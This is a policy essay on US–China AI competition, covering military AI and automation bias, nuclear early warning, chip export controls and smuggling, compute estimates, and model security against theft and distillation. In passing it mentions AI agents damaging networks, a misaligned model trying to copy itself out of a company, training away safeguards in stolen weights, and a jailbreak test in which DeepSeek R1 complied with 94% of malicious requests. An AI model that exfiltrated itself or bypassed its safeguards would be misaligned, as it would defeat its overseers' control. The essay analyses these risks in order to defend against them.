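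Feffer's *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* reports a US Air Force exercise in which AI produced targeting plans over 100 times faster than people, and 97% of its plans were viable, compared with 48% of theirs. If those figures hold up in war, refusing to use the system would also lead to deaths. But an exercise can't reproduce everything an enemy might do, which is a reason for caution about impressive results.

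Brittleness and automation bias make each other worse. Suppose a system mislabels 2% of targets in tests and reviewers catch 90% of its mistakes, so 2 mislabeled targets in every 1,000 get through. If the error rate rises to 10% in war and hurried reviewers catch only half of the mistakes, 50 in every 1,000 get through.

Speed can also turn an accident into a wider conflict. Cooper praised AI for helping commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and a Chinese commander near Taiwan would want the same advantage. After the Belgrade bombing, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two governments had weeks to calm the crisis. They might not have that long if a drone misidentified a ship and each side's software immediately recommended a counterattack.

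### Nuclear command

A wrong recommendation would be most dangerous in a nuclear crisis. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. The system had misidentified reflected sunlight as launches.

Even a very accurate attack-warning system would mostly give false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and an AI never misses one but gives a false alarm every ten years. About 99% of its alarms would be false. Cutting false alarms to one a century would still leave about 91% false, and officers might trust the improved system more.

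On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle is useful, but it is a political statement, neither side can verify the other's compliance, and the leaders didn't define human control. Because it covers only the decision itself, an AI could still analyse the warning data and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree or disagree.

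Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have given assurances about keeping humans in charge, but doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They also warn that enemies could manipulate an AI adviser or use AI to attack command systems. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to discuss human judgement with China, and the two governments could use those talks to say what the Lima statement covers. They could start with warning systems, where a person can formally keep control while depending almost entirely on a machine.

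### Does this replace a race or add to one?

Military adoption could be an alternative to racing, since most of the uses in the table don't require a frontier model, but the Pentagon wants frontier models too. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a court declaration in which the Pentagon's AI chief said that a version of xAI's Grok runs inside Maven and supports targeting, and that it has features that no other frontier model has.

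The military's contracts with leading AI developers seem small so far. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined limit of $800 million is less than 1% of the annualized revenue OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached by August 2026. Later contracts may be larger, but developers don't yet rely on military sales to pay for the next generation of models.

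Political support may be worth more to AI developers than the revenue from military contracts. The Justice Department used a declaration about Grok to oppose a lawsuit over gas turbines at xAI's Mississippi data centre, arguing that shutting down the turbines would threaten national security. Once the armed forces depend on a developer, its data centres are easier to defend in court, and it is also harder to delay its models.

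The Pentagon's demands also affect what developers are willing to refuse. Klare reports that the Pentagon barred Anthropic after the company declined to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that OpenAI and others took over Anthropic's role. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, so a large developer can survive such a refusal, but a smaller one that depends on defence contracts might not.

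Rapid fielding can also become a race of its own, even if frontier progress stops. If American forces can attack 1,000 targets in a day, Chinese commanders will want to match them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in Perry World House's collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so a rival can't easily see what a system is for. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. Running Maven on commercial models makes military AI harder to recognise, and may also give an enemy a reason to treat a commercial data centre as a military target.

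A government that wants an alternative to racing would therefore have to change how it buys AI. It could use older, well-tested models for most work and reserve frontier models for jobs that need them, such as cyber defence. The 30-day rule instead favours new models over well-tested ones. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's July models took almost four months to appear, so under that rule the forces could have had the models for about three months before anyone outside the company published such a review.

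### Lower misalignment risk, higher accident risk

| Question | Military use of existing AI | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it advance frontier capability? | A little, through contracts and political support | Large contracts that require the newest models |
| Does it shorten testing? | Yes, under the current American strategy | An independent test office that can delay deployment |
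| Does it put unreliable systems where errors kill? | Yes, and this is its main danger | Limiting AI to logistics and analysis until it passes realistic tests |
| Does it make the rival more fearful? | Yes, especially if AI speeds up attacks | Clear limits near nuclear forces, and ways to call the other side quickly |
| Can it be reversed? | Partly, as long as people can still do the work | Loss of trained staff, or a rival that has adopted the same methods |

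Using existing AI in the armed forces carries less misalignment risk than racing to AGI, because a drone that recognises tanks has little chance to pursue aims of its own. That advantage shrinks as armed forces adopt agents. Agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do far more serious damage inside a command network than they did there.

Using existing AI in the armed forces carries a higher risk of accidents than a laboratory race to AGI, because militaries immediately deploy their systems around weapons and enemies. The risk of escalation is also higher, at least in the near term. A government that stays out of the AGI race could still start a war by using a badly tested targeting system.

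### Safeguards, and how to tell if they are failing

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't say how long a person must spend on a target or what that person must see. These safeguards are more specific:

| Safeguard | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Every target record has a date, and old ones need a new image before a strike | Commanders grant waivers because the list is too long |
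| Reviewers have enough time and can reject a target without penalty | Review times fall while rejections drop towards zero |
| Testers try to fool each new model before units receive it | The release date is fixed before testing begins |
| Units practise without AI | Nobody on a shift can plan a strike by hand |
| Investigators publish what went wrong, including AI's role | Findings stay secret for months while the system spreads |
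| No AI gives a nuclear warning without independent evidence | Officers use one AI to confirm another that has the same data |

Several of these signs have already appeared. The Minab findings remain unpublished, and *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, published on the little-known site Developments Today, reports that the Pentagon ordered every service to adopt Maven by September 2026.

Armed forces could also measure automation bias. During exercises, supervisors could slip a few false targets, such as a hospital with an outdated military label, into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 19 out of 20 when they have ten minutes for each target but only 11 when they have one minute, commanders would know how much accuracy they were giving up for speed.

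## Using export controls to hold a lead

Export controls aim to hold back a rival, whereas spreading AI through the economy and the armed forces strengthens a country directly. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, so that Chinese developers have less compute and American developers can stay ahead without speeding up.

### What the controls cover

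American regulators judge a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have generally needed a licence to sell chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the US government claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

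The controls on chipmaking machines limit which chips China can make for itself. Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which often need several passes to print what an EUV machine prints in one. This is slower and spoils more chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) don't expect China to have an equivalent of the most advanced machines until after 2030. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, China also can't yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor.

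### From October 2022 to the rules in force now

Washington imposed the first controls one month before ChatGPT came out, according to a discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. The people who designed the controls were therefore betting on how much AI would matter, especially for cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
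|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China versions of its chips with slower connections between them |
| October 2023 | Changed the thresholds and covered Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world | Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Added many Chinese companies, more tools and high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers had to rely more on stockpiles |
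| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20 | Nvidia lost billions of dollars in sales |
| Summer 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Agreed to license the much stronger H200 | Beijing limited imports |
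| November 2026 | Restricted rented access and sales to five more countries | Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence |

The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Allowing its export again broke with a strong consensus. As recently as March 2025, no major American technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Licensing the H200 was a much bigger step, because that chip has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called that decision "nuts" (quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*).

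The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on rented chips into line with those on shipped ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule also formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the parameters of some AI models.

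Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough compute to run a product but not to train a frontier model, unless they can combine chips from many data centres that regulators don't recognise as linked.

### Where the controls leak

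Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

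The hearing didn't settle how many chips had reached China. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, obtained chips. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, a new Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and almost no money. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions' worth of chips without needing a licence. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang testified that he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

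A single smuggling network can make a difference. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be more than 60,000 chips.

Renting computing power from foreign clouds has probably been a bigger leak. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, relays a South China Morning Post report that China would get the equivalent of 1 million H100s this way in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei should make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but its newest has half the performance of an H100, so the year's output equals roughly 750,000 H100s. The 2027 forecast came out before the November rule, which may slow China more than any ban on a particular chip.

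Stockpiles help China through the first years of each new control. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips before the rules tightened. Huawei also built up a large stock of processors that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, had made for it through intermediaries. The November rule restores restrictions meant to prevent this.

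Some gaps remain. McGuire points out that exporters can still sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese companies inside the United States. Bresnick (2026) notes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that these data centres serve customers around the world. The November rule doesn't seem to stop a Thai company from running Alibaba's open-weight model on rented Nvidia chips, because the customer isn't Chinese.

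Congress may close more of these gaps. McGuire expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of ASML's best DUV machines. A third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that their chips are still where they should be, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

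### How much compute China has

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and then how many of Huawei's Ascend chips would fit. They estimate that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

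Horinger also uses power inefficiently. If its four main buildings are equally large and three are running, it needs about 2.6 kilowatts to do the work of one H100, twice what an eight-H100 Nvidia server needs per chip. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips is probably a tighter limit than power.

Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia will make four times as many AI chips as Huawei in 2026, and that each Nvidia B300 will do about seven times the work of a Huawei Ascend 950. Huawei's total output of computing power would therefore be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, even if it makes its chips larger and starts stacking circuits.

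Huawei's Ascend chips are good enough for some important work. In December 2026, DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 was already handling a substantial share of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But serving users is easier than training a model, because a developer can split the work among many small groups of chips. In May, Anthropic cited government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model at the time on banned American chips.

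The controls don't stop China from training a large model. At 40% of peak speed, Horinger alone could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, or twelve weeks if the low estimate of its capacity is right. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. But China lacks the compute to train such models repeatedly while also running thousands of experiments and serving hundreds of millions of users.

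*America and China*, by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute nationwide, and *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at about nine. The gap in data-centre power is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two. But much of that capacity doesn't run AI, and Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Even for China's total data-centre capacity, published estimates differ by a factor of 15, so any single ratio deserves some suspicion.

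### Why a sevenfold advantage buys only months

Wang estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by only six to nine months, even though the US has seven times the compute. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows tenfold a year in both countries, then a country with equally good algorithms and one seventh of the chips would be about ten months behind, because sevenfold growth takes about ten months at that rate.

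Under the same assumption, stricter enforcement would lengthen the lead from roughly ten months to thirteen, by raising the compute advantage from seven to one in Rhodium Group's transactional projection to twelve to one in its strict one. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would require an advantage of between ten to one and a hundred to one, and compute alone seems unlikely to achieve that.

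Anthropic could reply that the calculation wrongly assumes both countries have equally good algorithms. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips, so a country with fewer chips should fall behind in algorithms too, and fall behind faster once AI does much of the research. Stopping distillation might also add to the lead. But Chinese developers can learn from published research, which reduces the effect.

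AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives another reason to doubt national totals: what matters is the compute in a single project. If the United States had seven units of compute split equally among five developers, and China put its one unit into a single project, that project would have more than two thirds as much compute as any American one. Controls that frightened Beijing into pooling its chips could therefore narrow the gap between the leading projects even as the national gap grew.

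Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's compute shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without the controls, Chinese developers would probably have had less compute than American ones.

### Do the controls backfire?

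Supporters argue that the controls make AI safer as well as keeping America ahead. Anthropic says that if Chinese developers were level with American ones, companies on both sides would release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it would benefit from controls whether or not they improved safety. Its argument that a close race makes AI less safe is still plausible, and people who worry about racing make it too.

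The consultant Paul Triolo makes the opposite case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. He argues that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths and pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. He also argues that they have turned a commercial contest into a race to AGI and made an international safety regime impossible, because it would need China's participation. This last claim looks too strong, since Treasury Secretary Bessent was still planning talks with China about human control of AI in November 2026, the same month Washington tightened the controls. But Triolo may still be right that China would offer more in such talks if it didn't suspect they were meant to keep it behind.

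The dispute over self-sufficiency depends on what China would have done without the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before 2022, and American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* argues that China already has the motive to catch up, so American sales only provide the means. So the controls didn't start the drive for self-sufficiency, but they may have made it more successful. A Chinese company that could buy Nvidia's best chips would have little reason to put up with Huawei's, and Huawei learns from every customer it gains.

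Beijing's response to the H20 and H200 suggests that lifting the controls wouldn't undo the push they gave China toward self-sufficiency. An opinion piece in the Washington Times (2026) argued that China lacked interest in the H200 because its companies had learned that Washington could cut them off abruptly. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency but would still slow its AI. If so, most of the push has already happened, and loosening the controls would reverse little of it.

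Chip sales and tool sales also affect China's self-sufficiency differently, because the first take customers from Huawei while the second help it make more chips. An official who mainly feared a strong Chinese chip industry might therefore allow some chip sales but should keep the limits on tools. The drawback is that China would have more compute in the meantime.

How much that matters depends on when AGI arrives. Brookings argues for looser controls if superintelligence isn't near, since strict ones would cut American companies off from the world's largest chip market for little benefit. That reasoning is sound, but Brookings supports it by arguing that AI progress has plateaued, and METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic suggests otherwise. If AGI comes before 2030, Huawei will probably still be about four years behind, and its independence will have come too late. If AGI takes until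 2040, the controls may have helped create a competitor that sells chips worldwide.

### Taiwan

The controls could make a war over Taiwan more or less likely. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) predicts that they will help delay an invasion by slowing China's military modernisation, which gives the United States time to strengthen Taiwan's defences and build chip factories elsewhere. Triolo fears that they could make war more likely. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan to cut off their chips. The controls also reduce what China would lose in a war, since it can no longer buy the island's best AI chips.

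But cutting off the chip supply would be a poor way to win a short race. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute and China one, and an attack stops American growth while China's compute goes on doubling every year. China would need almost three years to catch up, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. In practice, a war would damage China's own chip supply too. The danger is greater if Beijing wants only to stop the United States from reaching AGI, because an attack could do that without helping China get there first. A government that relies on chip controls therefore has a strong reason to assure Beijing that it isn't about to use AI to dominate China.

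### Spending the lead on caution or on speed

A country that slows its rival with export controls can use the time it gains to test its models further or to extend its lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and the controls add three months. It can spend those three months testing its next model and still be six months ahead at release, or it can release the model on the original date and be nine months ahead. The controls don't make developers choose the extra testing.

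Supporters of export controls disagree about how to use the time gained. At the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that America block chip sales because "losing this race is not an option". Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, also wanted to keep American chips from the Chinese military, but promised to fight "unlimited development" of AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends a longer lead partly to allow time for managing risks, while John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead in the race (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*).

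Anthropic's paper mixes the two uses. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. Anthropic describes this as breathing room to set rules for AI. But a country using its lead to be more cautious would expect the lead to stop growing, or even shrink. Amodei's later call to slow frontier AI development while tightening chip controls is more consistent, because he says what the extra time is for.

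In the 2016 model of an AI race, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by its rival's enmity, or fear of losing. Export controls therefore make caution easier only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.4. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 and enmity stays the same, that limit rises to 0.6. If they also raise enmity to 1, the limit falls to 0.3, which is lower than it was without controls.

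The commenter alesziegler has a similar worry and concludes that Washington should ease the controls if superintelligence is near, since this would reduce the competitive pressure that prevents a pause. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Salib (2026) would rather use the threat of trade restrictions to win a mutual slowdown, but warns that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Both have a point, since controls can give Beijing a reason to negotiate, but only if it can get them eased by agreeing to something.

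### Rating the controls

| Question | Export controls | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it advance frontier capability? | They slow China's, but chips that China can't buy may go to American developers | Limits on the compute that American developers use for research |
| Does it shorten testing? | No, and a longer lead leaves room for more | Officials who treat every gain in the lead as something to protect |
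| Does it put unreliable systems where errors kill? | Not directly | A rival that rushes weaker systems into its armed forces to compensate |
| Does it make the rival more fearful? | Yes, and this is their main danger | Public conditions for easing them, and an American slowdown that China can see |
| Can it be reversed? | The rules can, but not the factories and habits they encourage in China | Early changes, before Chinese customers have moved to Huawei |

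These ratings are much better than those for racing, as long as the United States uses at least part of its lead to proceed more cautiously. If it uses the whole lead to move faster, the export controls become part of a race.

To judge whether the controls work, officials should look first at how much compute China can use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies need licences by mid-February 2027, so rented capacity should fall well short of the 2.8 million H100s forecast for the end of that year. If it falls in Malaysia but rises in countries the rule doesn't name, Chinese companies have only changed where they rent. If the controls work, the lead in models should also lengthen, perhaps a year later, because new chips take time to affect new models. If the gap in compute keeps growing but the gap in models doesn't, the controls are imposing costs without gaining any time.

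A rise in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's would be an early sign that export controls were backfiring. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei's production will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, so a rise to 8% would suggest that China was becoming self-sufficient in chips sooner than expected. An order from Beijing to pool chips in one project, or military pressure on Taiwan after a new restriction, would be more serious.

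How developers use the lead needs to be measured separately from its size. If export controls widened the American lead from six months to nine but developers still tested each model for the same few weeks, none of the extra three months would have gone to safety.

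## Protecting models from theft and copying

Export controls limit a rival's access to chips, but a rival can also catch up by copying the leader's models. If China can copy a new American model within weeks, building that model sooner advances both countries and adds almost nothing to the American lead.

### What a six-month gain is worth

Suppose China, working alone, is six months behind, and the United States spends enough to finish its next model six months early. If China can't copy the model, the American lead grows from six months to twelve. The table shows what happens if it can.

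| Time until China has a copy | Lead without the extra speed | Lead with it | Added to the lead | China gets the capability sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months or more | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 0 |
| 9 months | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 0 | 6 months |

Every month the United States saves in developing an AI capability either lengthens its lead or brings the capability to China sooner. If China can copy the capability in six months or less, all of the time saved only brings it to China sooner. Better security that increases the copying time from one month to six adds five months to the American lead without faster development.

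The example assumes that China can use a copy as well as the United States can use the original. With about a seventh of the compute, China could run only about a seventh as many copies, so the United States would keep some of its advantage even if China stole a perfect copy. Rapid progress would also make the stolen model obsolete sooner, though a thief who had succeeded once might also steal its successor.

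The United States would lose some of its lead even without theft. Arbel and Tokson point out that when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. They admit that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, but those leads depend on factories and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than software.

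### Weights, ideas and answers

A developer can lose its weights (the model's parameters), its research ideas, or the skills that a rival extracts by distillation.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, without the developer's monitoring, and can train away its safeguards. But weights are also the easiest of these assets to guard, because they are large files that a company can keep in a few places. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabit per second, moving out a two-terabyte model would take about six months.

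A rival that steals research ideas can use them to improve every model it builds afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing ideas that put a developer a year ahead would save the thief roughly two thirds of its training compute. The thief would still need chips and good engineers, but China has both. Ideas are also hard to contain because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give away an important one in a short conversation.

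Anyone who can use a model can distil it by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This usually transfers selected skills rather than the whole model. A rival could copy those skills even if the company protected its weights perfectly. The only complete defence is to keep the model off the market, which also means giving up its customers.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging AI companies' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack that a company's defences are likely to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, including rough limits on the attacker's resources.

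| Level | What it should withstand | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and employees who turn against the company | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
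| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. Either way, they can't count on stopping a competent intelligence agency.

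The most capable states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. If each operation had a 10% chance of success against a company at level 3, at least one of seven attempts would more likely than not succeed. Much weaker attackers have already got into OpenAI. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that the security start-up Hacktron took control of two employee accounts in July. Hacktron didn't steal a model, but a state would have far more people and time.

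Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard would require companies to keep their most important models on a network with no outside connections, in shielded buildings where nobody works alone. Suitable buildings and chips take years to design and build, so a company that waits until it has a dangerous model will be too late. Under the plan, companies would prepare early enough to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

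Security level 5 is expected to matter most for a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more for internal use than for sale. Many of the same defences would also help contain a misaligned model that tried to copy itself outside the company. Security therefore reduces the risk of misalignment as well as theft, which is unusual among ways of competing with China.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies might need government help with levels 4 and 5, for example in vetting staff. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should treat security at these companies as its own responsibility. This seems right for level 5, since no company can be expected to outspend a state to protect something whose theft would mostly hurt other people.

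### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They think Beijing probably knew. They also accuse Moonshot of using data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that alarmed David Sacks in July.

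The dates in one part of the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mismatch is a reason for them to publish more of their evidence.

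China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

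The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. But the American companies' terms restrict using their models to build competitors, while DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, so an American company that distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission. Chinese officials took a softer line in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026).

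### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

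None of the published figures show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured this. The volume of data is small compared with what pretraining uses. If each exchange were 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3.

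But a small amount of data can matter a lot in the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason, write code and act as an agent. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. Most of the skills the agencies list are learned in these later stages. Distillation therefore probably explains a good deal about how Chinese companies finish their models, but much less about how they build the underlying large models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

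Distillation can help China's armed forces even if it only partly explains how China is catching up. A separate Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The agencies want American companies to detect suspicious use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation by deception is illegal. Sharing information seems the safest of these measures, because a campaign spread across several companies may look harmless to each of them.

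Altering answers is riskier. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It would flag 90 distillers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If one of those customers were a hospital, altered answers meant to stop Chinese distillers could cause an accident there. If the company openly refused service instead, the customer could at least complain.

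### What stronger security costs

Level 5 requires special buildings, new chips and more guards, but the lost research time may matter more than the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to be a small burden, level 3 to be noticeable, and levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works. Their level 4 measures for protecting ideas include a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. At level 5, researchers could not work remotely, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive projects, although good research often combines ideas from several. Limits on moving data might also stop a company from training one model across several data centres.

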